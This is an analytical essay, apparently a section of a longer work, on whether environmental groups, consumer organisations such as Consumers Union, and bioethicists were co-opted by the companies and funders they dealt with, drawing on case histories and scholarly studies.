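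Brune took over in March 2010 and met the New York and Pennsylvania delegates within two days. The Club soon stopped calling gas "clean" and removed the word "bridge" from its energy policy. It also turned down a further $30 million, though Chesapeake said the two sides had "mutually agreed" to end the funding, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Clean Energy Gets Dirty*. Brune told Time that advocates "shouldn't take money from industries and companies you're trying to change". By 2012 the Club had a Beyond Natural Gas campaign and was trying to block gas exports.

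Corporate gifts like these cause scandals, but routine foundation grants probably do more to shape the movement. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) compares foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 with an inventory of the environmental organisations active in those years. Foundations favoured older groups, groups in the Northeast and groups that avoided protest. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients. In 2000, a little over 5% went to groups with alternative outlooks, especially environmental justice, which opposes the concentration of pollution in poor and minority communities. Jenkins and colleagues count even that share as a sign of change.

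This resembles the channelling that Jenkins and Eckert found in the civil rights movement. It does not show whether groups gave up protest to win grants or won grants because they had never protested.

### The failed climate bill

Foundations also helped decide how the movement would fight climate change. In August 2007 a group of them published *Design to Win*, a plan for climate philanthropy that prioritised a legal cap on carbon emissions. Major foundations then committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to a new organisation, ClimateWorks, to pay for this and other climate work.

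The groups that would negotiate the cap had already joined the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which went public in January 2007. It brought the heads of more than two dozen large companies together with EDF, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Nature Conservancy and a few other environmental organisations. Each member paid $100,000 a year. They planned to agree on a cap-and-trade bill in private and then present it to Congress, where the companies were supposed to win over Republicans.

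Skocpol thinks the bargaining was lopsided from the start. A company could negotiate inside USCAP for a bill that suited it while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups could not publicly demand a tougher bill without the deal falling apart. Krupp had also built a career on the idea that such deals worked. The groups therefore kept conceding, on free permits for polluters and on offsets, which let a company pay for reductions elsewhere instead of cutting its own emissions.

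The House passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and no Republican senator would support any version. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on passing it.

Skocpol explains the failure by comparing the climate campaign with the campaign for health insurance reform, which succeeded in March 2010. Foundations, donors and member groups had put $47 million into Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community organisations that could lobby members of Congress in their own districts. The coalition did not get the public insurance plan it wanted, but it kept pushing for the weaker bill. Climate campaigners spent more, but mostly on advertising. Al Gore's organisation alone had $80 million to $100 million a year. In a May 2009 poll, only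 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

The comparison is useful, but it covers only two bills, and they faced different problems. Health reform passed the Senate on Democratic votes, but Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose a carbon cap. Better local organising might not have changed that. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol also objected to readers who took the study as an indictment of environmentalists, replying that the main problem she had identified was Republican extremism. David Roberts, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, agreed that the environmental groups had misread the Republican Party but pointed out that most of Washington had too.

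Congress passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. Harvard's Belfer Center contrasts it with the 2009 bill, whose "insider strategy" had not built a broad enough coalition. But the 2022 law passed as a budget measure, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so its passage is weak evidence that a broader coalition would have saved the earlier bill.

USCAP looks like co-optation in one respect, since the environmental groups lost much of their freedom to object. It is much less clear that their business partners wanted the bill to fail, because some had spent years negotiating it and the decisive opposition came from outside the partnership.

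### How recycling became a business

Recycling began as a fairly radical project. In the six months after the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, volunteers opened about 3,000 nonprofit recycling centres. According to *Social Movements, Field Frames and Industry Emergence* (Lounsbury, Ventresca and Hirsch, 2002), they hoped recycling would bring neighbours together, create jobs in poor districts and make communities less dependent on large manufacturers.

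Many of the centres soon had piles of material that nobody would buy, and some closed in the recession of 1974. City governments and the waste industry preferred incinerators that generated electricity. In 1978 Cliff Case, a New York lawyer, founded the National Recycling Coalition to bring recycling back into the discussion. He courted the big waste companies and reassured supporters of incineration that recycling would complement incineration.

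Neil Seldman of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance thought this was a mistake, partly because incinerators and recyclers compete for the same paper. The incinerator in Hempstead, New York, needed 750,000 tons of rubbish a year, but forecasters expected the town to produce only 640,000 tons of burnable rubbish. Seldman left the coalition in the mid-1980s and worked with local groups to fight new plants. By one count, such groups blocked 28 of 34 proposed incinerators in the late 1980s.

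The waste companies developed a version of recycling that could make money. Their trucks collected recyclables from the kerb, and households washed and sorted them for free, as the volunteer centres had taught them to. The number of kerbside programmes rose from 1,042 in 1988 to 9,559 in 2000. By 1998, the two largest companies, Waste Management and Browning-Ferris, were each earning around $600 million from recycling. One person in the field said that nonprofits had tested the idea so well that "big capital has come in and taken over".

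Lounsbury and colleagues conclude that the recycling industry needed both Case's alliance with the companies and the protests against incinerators. Part of their evidence is that *Waste Age*, the main trade magazine, gave recycling its own category in 1985, before kerbside collection took off. But the waste companies' trade association had bought the magazine in 1980, so its coverage may reflect the companies' plans as much as the activists' influence. The interviews with activists and industry insiders are stronger evidence.

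As with community mediation, the technique spread widely but lost most of its political purpose. By 2000, people who had joined in 1970 to reduce waste would have been fairly pleased, but not those who had joined to restructure the economy.

### The case for co-optation and the reply

The journalist Mark Dowie made the best-known case against the large environmental groups in *Losing Ground* (1995). He argued that they had exchanged confrontation for access in Washington and lost touch with local activists, in whom he placed most of his hope. *Protest Inc.* (2014), by Peter Dauvergne and Genevieve LeBaron, extends the argument to activism in general. It contends that big advocacy organisations have come to think and act like companies, looking for solutions that markets can accommodate and no longer questioning the growth in consumption behind the damage.

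Walmart fits this criticism well. Inside Philanthropy reported that its chief executive later acknowledged that the company's carbon emissions had risen since its sustainability campaign began in 2005, because the chain had expanded. Emissions might have risen further without EDF's help, but EDF and Walmart were working to make each shop more efficient and were never likely to consider whether there should be fewer shops.

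The acid rain law is the best evidence against the critics. Business leaders helped design it, and EDF took the approach Dowie distrusted. Pollution still fell because the law's emissions cap bound power companies whether or not they sympathised, whereas McDonald's could have ignored EDF's advice. This suggests that enforceability matters more than whether activists and executives get along.

Gamson's table is also hard to apply to the movement as a whole, because its parts ended up in different places.

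| Group and demand | Acceptance | New advantages | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDF on acid rain | Yes | An enforceable cap | Full response |
| Protesters against McDonald's foam | No, the company dealt with EDF | No more foam sandwich boxes | Preemption |
| Sierra Club on gas, 2007 to 2010 | Yes, as an ally against coal | None on gas drilling | Co-optation, later reversed |
| Environmental groups in USCAP | Yes from partners, no from the bill's opponents | None | Co-optation or collapse |
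| Community recyclers | Little, the companies dealt with Case's coalition | More recycling but no community control | Preemption or collapse |

USCAP's outcome can be classified in two ways because Gamson's scheme is designed for groups with a single antagonist. In this case, companies accepted the environmental groups, but senators defeated them.

The five tests give similarly mixed results. On money, EDF took nothing from its corporate partners but a great deal from Walmart's owners, while the Sierra Club took money from the gas industry and then refused more. The employment test counts against co-optation, because the people who negotiated with McDonald's and Walmart kept working for EDF.

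EDF's choice of work looks like stronger evidence of co-optation. Its partnerships concentrated on packaging, fuel and energy, where cutting pollution often saves the partner money. But Krupp announced EDF's turn to business in 1986, before it had any corporate partners, so the partnerships cannot have caused this change in its goals. The recycling movement's social aims, by contrast, did shrink as the waste companies took over.

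The Sierra Club does best on opposition. The *Wall Street Journal* complained that the Club's Beyond Coal campaign had "all but shut down new coal plants", in a passage that the industry lawyer Greg Russell reproduced in *Target* (2012). The newspaper was an opponent with little reason to flatter the Club, although cheap gas was also hurting coal. The Club then turned against the gas industry, which had helped to pay for the campaign. Its chapters gave members a way to challenge the national leadership, and the New York members had begun to change the Club's policy on gas before they knew about Chesapeake's money.

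## Consumer groups, product testing and safety agencies

Consumer groups faced the same choice about company money as the environmental groups, and the best known of them built its business on refusing it. Consumers Union, now named after its magazine, *Consumer Reports*, has tested products and sold the results to consumers since 1936. It stayed independent of manufacturers, but within about ten years it had dropped half of its founding purpose. A second group of advocates, led by the lawyer Ralph Nader, wanted laws instead of ratings. They won several, but their most ambitious bill failed in 1978.

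### The strike at Consumers' Research

Consumers Union broke away from Consumers' Research, a product-testing group founded in 1929. The older group's head, the engineer F. J. Schlink, had become famous with *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, an exposé of fraudulent advertising. He wrote the book with another engineer, Arthur Kallet, and the two later fell out, according to Time's *Guinea Pigs Friends*. By 1933 Consumers' Research had more than 42,000 subscribers, according to *Consumers Union*, an encyclopedia entry. That year Schlink moved the staff from New York City to a village in New Jersey, where they worked long hours for low pay.

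When three employees tried to form a union, Schlink fired them. Forty-one people walked out in September 1935, as the historian Lawrence Glickman recounts in *The Strike in the Temple of Consumption*. Schlink hired strikebreakers and private detectives and called the strikers communists. Rutgers University Libraries' *Labor-Consumers' Research Strike Records* reports that strikers and their supporters stoned the buildings in October, and that Roger Baldwin, who had helped set up the Garland Fund, formed a committee to arbitrate. It also reports that Consumers' Research lost a case before the National Labor Relations Board but ignored the order to rehire the dismissed workers.

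The strikers, Kallet among them, gave up and founded Consumers Union in February 1936, with the economist Colston Warne as president. According to Duke University Libraries' *Early History*, it aimed to advise people on what to buy and to report on the conditions of the workers who made the products. Union leaders sat on its Labor Advisory Board. The first issue's editorial, which Grahame (1991) analyses in *Finding the reader*, argued that nobody could maintain decent living standards "simply by reporting on the quality and the price of products". A textile worker's family living on $11 a week needed a better wage more than advice about brands.

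### Why the labour reports stopped

Some members objected at once. "Your job is to help consumers, not workers", one complained, and in October 1937 a reader accused the magazine of hiding labour propaganda among its product tests. For years the editors answered such complaints by quoting their founding editorial, but in the mid-1940s they stopped covering working conditions.

According to Bunk's *Can Consumer Groups Be Radical?*, Glickman attributes this to anti-communist pressure. The House Un-American Activities Committee put Consumers Union on a list of subversive organisations in 1944. According to the University of Illinois Library's *Nothing Could Have Astonished Me More*, the Better Business Bureaus publicised the listing in 1951, and Ohio schools briefly banned the magazine from classrooms. The bureaus had grown out of an earlier business campaign against fraud, which *Private Cops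 on the Fraud Beat* (2011) traces largely to executives who wanted to head off government regulation of advertising. The bureaus therefore had a competing idea of who should protect consumers.

The sociologist Hayagreeva Rao offered a more general explanation in the 1998 study *Caveat emptor*. AcaWiki's summary of the study presents the story as a contest between two frames, or public accounts of what a consumer watchdog is for. Consumers' Research offered impartial expertise to individual buyers, while Consumers Union wanted testing to be part of a wider movement for social change. To explain why an organisation takes on some tasks and not others, Rao looked at pressure from outsiders whose acceptance it needed, whereas economists often compare costs.

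The impartial tester was easier for them to accept because people already knew expert testing from standards bodies and laboratories, and testing soap didn't challenge anyone's views on wages or property. Consumers Union gradually adopted its rival's model, and in Rao's words "the price of viability for the organization was abstinence from advocacy."

The narrow model did not guarantee success or protect a group from attack. Consumers' Research had used it from the start, yet an advertising publication still accused it of wanting "to overthrow capitalists", and Consumers Union eventually eclipsed it. Consumers Union did grow quickly after it dropped its labour reports. Talking Biz News' *A black eye for Consumer Reports* puts its circulation at 100,000 in 1946 and 400,000 four years later. But Americans were also buying cars and appliances in huge numbers after years of wartime shortages,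 and would probably have wanted ratings anyway.

Grahame thinks the magazine's format largely determined how people used it and who read it. Readers could use a table of ratings without looking at the labour reports, and no editorial could change that. The magazine therefore attracted people who wanted to compare products, and when Consumers Union eventually surveyed its readers, it found that they were mostly white, male and middle-class.

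These explanations fit together fairly well. Readers had complained since 1936 without getting their way, so their complaints alone can't explain why the labour coverage ended when it did. Political pressure explains the timing better, but not why the labour reports didn't return after the House committee took Consumers Union off its list in 1954. By then the magazine had several hundred thousand subscribers who had never asked for such reports.

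### How subscribers paid for independent tests

Consumers Union protected its tests by cutting the usual ties between reviewers and manufacturers. It took no advertising, so no company could punish a bad rating by withdrawing its ads. It bought its samples in ordinary shops, so manufacturers could not supply specially prepared ones. It also barred companies from quoting its ratings in their advertisements. Consumer Reports' *No Commercial Use Policy* explains that New York law supports this rule by forbidding the commercial use of a nonprofit tester's name or results without written consent.

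Consumers Union's rules required it to buy everything it tested, so it started with small, cheap items and moved on to costlier ones as subscriptions grew, according to EBSCO's *Consumers Union of the United States*.

This worked because a rating is worth money to its reader. Someone buying a washing machine can recover the price of a subscription by avoiding one bad model. Because the funding came from thousands of small payments, no single customer could threaten the budget. The testers also needed nobody's permission, since anyone can buy a washing machine and take it apart, whereas outside evaluators of AI models often depend on the developer for access.

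Lobbying has no such market, because a safer car or a fairer wage benefits people whether or not they paid for the campaign, so most let others pay. Subscriptions freed Consumers Union from depending on manufacturers, but it had to sell what subscribers would buy, which was ratings. This is a mild kind of funding dependence, with hundreds of thousands of payers instead of a few, and it pushed the organization in the same direction as the House committee did.

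Consumer Reports still gets most of its money from subscribers. Its *Financials* shows operating revenue of $244.4 million in the year to May 2025, of which $208.3 million came from subscriptions and other sales. The organization spent $97.4 million on producing content and $12.2 million, about 5% of its operating expenses, on advocacy and education.

However, "other sales" now include payments from companies. Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024) dates the change to about 2016, when manufacturers could first pay to reproduce whole articles on their websites. In 2020 Consumer Reports began a trial that let manufacturers pay to display a "CR Recommended" mark. YGS, its licensing agent, quoted $7,500 per model for six months on a manufacturer's own website. Consumer Reports' *Financial Statements* (2023) records $21.5 million of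 "other revenue", about a tenth of that year's sales. Most of it was referral fees, which sellers pay when a reader follows a link and buys something, and the rest included licences. These accounts contradict Consumer Reports' description of itself in *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness* as "Funded entirely by members and donors, not advertisers or corporations".

The licensing scheme has real safeguards. A manufacturer can apply only after Consumer Reports has published the rating, and an advertisement must link to a summary that includes the product's faults. Consumer Reports also says it will revoke the mark if a product becomes unsafe (Consumer Reports, 2021). Britain's equivalent, Which?, also charges for its logos, and says in *Our statement of editorial independence* that a separate team handles the sales.

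Consumer Reports still has an incentive to recommend more products, because only recommended ones can earn it a fee. Mouseprint's *Consumer Reports Relaxes Its Non-Commercialization Policy* (2024) reports that a Kia in a television advertisement was one of 153 recommended SUVs. That number may simply reflect a crowded market. A better check would compare the share of tested products recommended before and after 2020.

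### The car safety law

A rating helps buyers choose among the cars on sale, but it can't help them get a lifesaving feature that none of those cars has. Car makers resisted such features for years. In 1960, according to EBSCO, their lobbyists defeated a New York bill that would have required seat belts in new cars. Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed deaths on how companies designed cars, whereas the industry preferred to blame drivers.

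General Motors responded by investigating Nader. Joan Claybrook, who worked with Nader on the legislation, recalls in Streetsblog's *The auto industry went beserk* (2020) that the company had him followed and sent a woman to approach him in a supermarket. The scandal made Nader a national hero. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which for the first time required car makers to meet national safety standards. Nader sued General Motors, settled for $425,000 in 1970 and spent the money on more activism. The company therefore helped fund the movement, but it had no say in how the money was spent.

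Claybrook joined the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and in 1977 President Carter put her in charge of it. Carter also gave a senior post in the Department of Agriculture to Carol Tucker Foreman, who had run the Consumer Federation of America. Nader soon attacked Claybrook in *Portrait of a Citizen Activist Turned Bureaucrat*, which called her "bureaucratic putty" and pointed out that she could hire or fire only ten of the agency's more than 800 employees.

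The dispute over air bags bears out part of this complaint. Officials had first wanted automatic protection, such as air bags, in 1973 models. Nader's *Politics Delayed Car Safety* describes how Carter's first transport secretary, Brock Adams, delayed the requirement until some 1982 models. Adams's successor, Neil Goldschmidt, then asked Congress to postpone it again, and by Nader's account overruled Claybrook to do so. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, and the Supreme Court found in 1983 that it had not given adequate reasons. Air bags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. Claybrook's position did not give her the final say, but she had not changed sides. After leaving government she spent 27 years running Public Citizen, which Nader had founded and which accepts no corporate or government money.

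Many companies also hired staff for new consumer affairs departments, which handled complaints and told managers what customers disliked. In 1973 the people who ran these departments formed a professional association. Esther Peterson, who had been President Johnson's consumer adviser, joined the supermarket chain Giant Food in 1970 and helped it introduce unit prices and clearer dates on food. In 1977 she returned to government as President Carter's adviser and lobbied for a federal consumer agency that the grocery industry opposed. Her career is a good counterexample to the idea that taking a company's salary ends a person's independence.

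The departments themselves look more like co-optation. They adopted the movement's language and settled grievances one customer at a time, without giving consumers any collective say. Ron-El (2022) suggests in *Mobilizing Consumers* that this was easy because the movement's own methods, such as teaching people to complain, treated consumers as individuals, and a company could satisfy an individual with a refund.

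### How many lives the standards saved

NHTSA (2015) estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Its model works backwards from actual deaths. If a device halves the risk of dying in a crash, 100 deaths among people who had it imply that about 200 would have died without it, so it saved about 100. The agency repeats this calculation for each technology and adds up the results. The yearly estimate rises from 115 lives in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

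This estimate compares real roads with hypothetical ones on which no car had any of the equipment, so it does not show what would have happened without the 1966 act. NHTSA counts devices that manufacturers fitted before any rule required them, and improvements that no rule ever required. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), in The Regulatory Review, attributes 329,715 of the lives saved to seat belts, which work only if people wear them. Ron-El notes that in 1971 an advertising editor, furious about seat-belt buzzers, estimated that three-quarters of people chose not to buckle up. States began to require belt use in the mid-1980s, so state legislators deserve some of the credit.

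The agency also has an interest in showing that its rules work. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars take more risks, which would cancel some of the benefit and endanger pedestrians. Even if only a tenth of the total is due to the act, it saved about 61,000 people. Car makers' record before 1966 suggests they would not have improved safety as fast on their own.

### The defeat of the consumer agency

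The advocates next sought a federal office to represent consumers before other agencies, which heard constantly from industry lawyers. It looked achievable, since the Senate had passed a version in 1970 by 74 votes to 4, as Nader recalled in a later column. But the House rejected the bill by 227 votes to 189 in its final vote on 8 February 1978, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 747*.

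Businesses had meanwhile organised against the agency. In July 1975 General Motors (1975) sent the Ford White House a packet of newspaper editorials opposing it. The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels On Congress* lists the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Business Roundtable and Exxon among the other opponents. The advocates' "Nickel Campaign", which set up tables at shopping centres, had a budget of $15,000 to $20,000.

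Nader, in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, blamed campaign contributions and said that House members had privately admitted they could not risk alienating business donors. The manufacturers' association told its members that "Business deserves all the credit", in a message that Common Dreams (2023) reprinted. Both sides had reason to exaggerate the power of business, Nader to explain a defeat and the association to please its members. Some opponents, such as Rahall (1978), a West Virginia Democrat, simply objected to paying for a new bureaucracy to do what existing agencies should already be doing. This argument appealed to voters in a decade of high inflation.

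Ron-El adds that the movement had always depended on government. Federal programmes gave consumer groups resources and standing in the 1960s, and the national lobbies then organised people locally, so the movement grew mainly from the top down. In the later 1970s its leaders moved closer to the Democratic Party, which divided them. When politicians lost interest, the groups had too little support of their own to rely on, much like the climate campaigners of 2009 in Skocpol's account.

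None of this was co-optation. The companies fought the agency openly and won.

### Displacement or the price of being believed

Consumers Union is the harder case, and it helps to put the five tests to it at both ends of its history.

| Test | Consumers Union in 1936 | Consumer Reports in the 2020s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | Subscribers | Mostly subscribers, plus donors, referral fees and licences |
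| Who employs? | An organisation that former strikers founded | The same organisation, still independent of manufacturers |
| What do people work on? | Ratings of cheap goods, and labour conditions | Ratings of more than 2,000 products a year, and some lobbying |
| What are the stated goals? | Decent living standards, including fair wages | A safer, fairer and healthier marketplace |
| Who can still oppose the target at a cost to it? | Testers, with a small readership | Testers and lobbyists, with 4.6 million members |

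The organisation underwent some of what Merton called goal displacement, because ratings began as one means to better living standards and became its main purpose. As its goals narrowed, the workers who made the products lost an ally. But its power to hurt manufacturers grew, and the maker of a dangerous car had more to fear from the magazine in 1980 than in 1936. That would be an odd result if companies had absorbed the organisation.

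It is less certain that the group had to drop its labour reports for people to trust its ratings. Most of the complaints that Grahame quotes came from readers who wanted the ratings and disliked the politics, which is different from doubting the tests. Readers needed to believe that no manufacturer had paid for a good score, and the funding rules gave them that assurance. Rao even thought that the group's early radicalism helped to guarantee its impartiality. Dropping the labour reports protected the group from political attack and widened its readership, both of which mattered to an organisation that depended on subscriptions, but it probably did little to make the tests more credible.

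Consumers Union later returned to advocacy. Nader joined its board in 1967, and in 1970 it helped him found the Center for Auto Safety, which lobbied for stricter standards and recalls. Income from ratings was now paying for this kind of campaigning, which ratings could not replace. Nader resigned from the board in 1975 because Consumers Union still wanted to spend most of its money on testing products.

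## Bioethics and the industries it advises

Consumers Union could refuse manufacturers' money because its readers paid for the tests. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, has no paying readership to support it. Bioethicists mostly work for universities, hospitals, governments and companies, and many advise the people whose conduct they judge.

### How bioethics became a profession

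During the 1960s, scientists held many meetings about birth control, organ transplants, genetic engineering and other new biomedical technologies. Theologians joined the discussions, along with some philosophers, lawyers and sociologists. They soon had two permanent research centres, the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, and the Kennedy Center for Bioethics, founded in 1970. The National Academies describe these centres as the main source of academic bioethics.

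In 1972 Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years watching syphilis progress in poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Reports of similar experiments followed. In 1974 Congress created a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The sociologist John Evans explains in *A Critical History of Bioethics* (2022) how the commission's Belmont Report tied each of three principles to a practice. Respect for persons required informed consent. Beneficence required researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice required them to choose subjects fairly, without exploiting groups such as prisoners and orphans. Bioethicists later expanded the list to four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

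Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, apply these principles to each proposed study. Hospitals adopted them too, and hired ethics consultants to help when doctors, patients and families disagree, for example about ending life support. One textbook for these consultants includes a pocket card with the four principles. But the profession has no licence. A lawyer, philosopher, anthropologist or doctor can simply start using the title, as Boyce (2001) points out in *And now, ethics for sale?*

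Scholars disagree about whether bioethics was ever an opposition movement. The historian David Rothman depicts the early bioethicists as something like civil rights activists, according to First Things' *The Business of Medicine*. Evans calls their opposition to medicine a "founding myth", since doctors already believed in doing good and avoiding harm. Evans thinks doctors and scientists objected less to the principles than to losing their discretion in applying them.

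### The argument of *Playing God?*

In *Playing God?* (2002), Evans argues that the rise of bioethics as a profession narrowed the American debate about human genetic engineering. He uses a distinction from Max Weber. In a "thick" debate, people ask whether a technology serves the right ends as well as whether it works. In a "thin" debate, they take the ends as given and look for the best means. In a thick debate about gene editing, people might ask whether parents should design their children at all, while in a thin one they might ask whether the procedure is safe and the patient has agreed to it.

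At first, scientists talked openly about improving the human species. Theologians considered humanity's purposes their own subject, and from the mid-1960s they challenged the scientists' right to set them. The public took notice, and in 1968 Congress held hearings on a commission to oversee the new technologies. Scientists feared that politicians would start deciding which experiments to allow. They began to say that they wanted only to relieve suffering, according to Wolpe's (2003) review of the book. They also proposed government commissions that could advise but not regulate, according to Lammers's *Squelching moral debate* (2002).

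Theologians had been addressing the public, but the commissions wrote for officials, who needed rules they could apply to thousands of cases. An unelected official could not turn down a study because of a personal belief about God's plan, but could cite a short list of principles that everyone supposedly shared and so appear to be carrying out the public's values. Weighing four principles against each other also looked like a calculation that outsiders could check. Once the commissions had settled on their principles, their members no longer needed to argue about ends, so theologians had little left to contribute and the new bioethicists took their place.

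Evans thinks this made some objections almost impossible to express. Someone who believes humans should not have the power to alter their descendants' genes must now show that doing so would harm a particular individual. Apart from safety, the best objection bioethicists found was that people who do not yet exist cannot consent, which is a weak substitute for an argument about what one generation owes the next.

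Evans analysed the literature on human genetic engineering from 1958 to 1995, including who cited whom. Evans also studied documents and interviews from two commissions on the subject, one for the government and one for the United Methodist Church. The church commission is a useful comparison because it did not have to satisfy officials. Evans argues that neither the spread of democracy nor a general tendency of modern societies to reason this way explains the thinner debate.

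Citations are good evidence that theologians lost influence, but weaker evidence of why they lost it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, confirms that the American argument changed in the mid-1970s but suggests an additional cause. Around the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, people began to worry that a modified microbe would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. That fear could have displaced debate about the morality of redesigning humans even if no commission had drawn up principles.

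Wolpe, of the University of Pennsylvania, praises the book but objects that it counts authors as bioethicists only if they argue in the thin style. This excludes Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most bioethicists regard as founders of the field, and Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush chose to chair a national bioethics council. Evans (2014), in *Response to Callahan and Winslade*, accepts that the definition is stipulated and should be judged by its usefulness. This concession weakens the claim about bioethicists themselves but not the claim about government commissions.

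Wolpe also points out that the commissions' language is much like that of earlier research codes, such as the Nuremberg Code, so the commissions may not have invented thin argument. Wolpe asks whether a commission in a democracy should rule on ultimate ends when citizens can argue about them in newspapers and churches. Evans has moved partway toward this view and now calls fixed principles "the best of the bad options" for official bodies, provided the public really holds them.

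Bush's council is a partial counterexample to the thesis, because some of its members raised the questions about ends whose absence Evans regretted. But it did not restore agreement, and according to Commonweal, liberals pilloried it. A thicker debate is also not always better. In a 2003 review of *Playing God?*, Juho Ritola notes that nobody has given the phrase "playing God" a workable meaning, which is a legitimate reason for a commission to avoid it.

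### Drug companies as clients

By 2000 bioethicists also had customers in industry. *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, by the philosopher Carl Elliott (2001), described gifts to the centres where they worked. SmithKline Beecham gave Stanford's centre $1 million for a genetics programme, and nine companies supported the University of Pennsylvania's. Boyce put the industry's recent gifts to bioethics centres at $2 million or more, which was a significant sum for philosophers, though trivial for drug companies.

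Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, was the Hastings Center's largest annual corporate donor, giving $25,000 a year. In 2000 the centre's journal published a special issue critical of how doctors prescribed antidepressants. Lilly withdrew the gift and cited the issue as its reason. Some of Elliott's colleagues were encouraged that the editors had published it anyway. Others thought that if centres kept facing such choices, some would eventually choose the money. Both groups had a point, but if a centre quietly dropped a critical article to keep a donation, there would be no similar record of it.

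Money can also influence which questions bioethicists study. In a passage that Rampton quotes on the website PR Watch, Elliott describes how Lilly funded a $1.8 million project on the ethics of rationing in intensive care. Lilly was then selling a sepsis drug that cost $6,000 to $10,000 per patient. A bioethicist could sincerely argue that hospitals should not deny patients expensive drugs, and Lilly would benefit without having asked anyone to change their mind.

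Companies also set up their own ethics boards. Geron, a biotechnology company, was among the first, and the early boards consisted of unpaid theologians, according to Christianity Today. Paid consultants later replaced them, and some earned up to $100,000 a year in company stock. Glenn McGee of the University of Pennsylvania resigned from the board of Advanced Cell Technology in October 2000, after learning that the company was cloning endangered animals. He complained that the company had made no systematic effort to keep the board informed. The chair, Ronald Green of Dartmouth, replied that the company had asked the board about human embryos, not animals, and that it listened to the board's advice. Both accounts may be accurate, since a board can advise only on what the company chooses to show it. McGee later said in PR Watch's *Ethics on the Corporate Payroll* that companies "can't always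 afford to tell the ethicists what they are doing".

In 2004 the journal of the Hastings Center published *The Bioethics of Business*, an essay by Raymond De Vries and Charles Bosk on the relationship between consultants and corporate clients. In *Does Money Make Bioethics go 'Round?* (2008), De Vries and Keirns identify the client's choice of expert as the main problem with this relationship. They quote Michael West, the head of Advanced Cell Technology, who said that ethics has no ground rules comparable to those of accounting and that "it all depends on who you pick". A company can therefore hire someone who already approves of its plans, without having to corrupt anybody.

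Defenders of consulting compared ethicists to outside auditors, whose need for a good reputation keeps them honest. Elliott replied that another accountant can check an audit, but nobody can tell whether an ethicist changed position for good reasons or for money.

Two professional societies set up a task force on bioethicists' consulting for companies. Its report, *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubler and colleagues, 2002), appeared without the societies' endorsement. Elliott objected in the London Review of Books that the report approved of consulting for profit and that eight of its ten authors had done such work. They declined to disclose their clients or fees, although the journal that published the report required it.

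The best evidence against Elliott's worry is a study by Richard Sharp and colleagues of who funded the empirical research published in bioethics journals between 1990 and 2004. Most of the money came from governments, private foundations and universities, and the data did not support fears that industry had co-opted bioethics research. But De Vries and Keirns point out that empirical studies made up only about 5% of the articles in those journals. Sharp's study also relied on authors to disclose their funding and missed consulting that never led to a publication. Its findings are reassuring about surveys and interviews but provide little evidence about the paid advice Elliott described.

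### Review boards that compete for customers

Most review boards were originally part of universities and hospitals, but as companies moved their trials elsewhere, independent boards began to review studies for a fee. Elliott put the typical fee at $1,200 per study. A company that disliked one board's decision could try another, and a board could dismiss a member who objected too often. Elliott conceded there was no evidence that these boards did worse work than traditional ones.

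Traditional boards have conflicts of interest too. Elliott served on one at a psychiatric hospital, where companies wanted to run trials that would give some severely ill patients placebos for up to eight weeks, although effective drugs existed. The trials brought the hospital income, and several board members ran similar trials themselves. The board approved many of the trials over Elliott's objections, and the administration eventually dissolved the board and appointed new members.

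The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the system with a fictitious study. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how GAO investigators invented a device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent the study to three independent boards. One approved it unanimously after minor edits and recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". It never checked the company's false statement that regulators had already cleared the device. The other two boards asked for so much information that the investigators gave up. A member of one of those two later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

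The investigators also invented a review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans for a trial involving surgery, and five others inquired. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the fake board in its directory and approved the fake company's assurance that it would follow the rules for protecting research subjects. Three employees handled about 600 such filings a month and did not check whether the information was true.

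GAO tested only three boards, which it chose for their light paperwork, so the result cannot show how often commercial boards fail. It also tested no university boards for comparison. Two of the three gave up a possible customer by asking hard questions, which suggests that depending on fees does not determine what a board will do. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that failed as Coast IRB. Coast soon announced that it would close, after regulators cited five "serious violations", according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

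### The case for bioethics

The strongest evidence of bioethics' influence is in the law. American researchers cannot begin a clinical trial of an experimental drug or medical device until a review board has approved it, and they must obtain the subjects' consent. These rules bind even companies that never wanted a bioethicist's advice. The rules have gaps. In 2009 they did not cover some privately funded research, including the surgical trial that GAO's fake board could have approved. Even so, researchers could not legally repeat the Tuskegee study under these rules.

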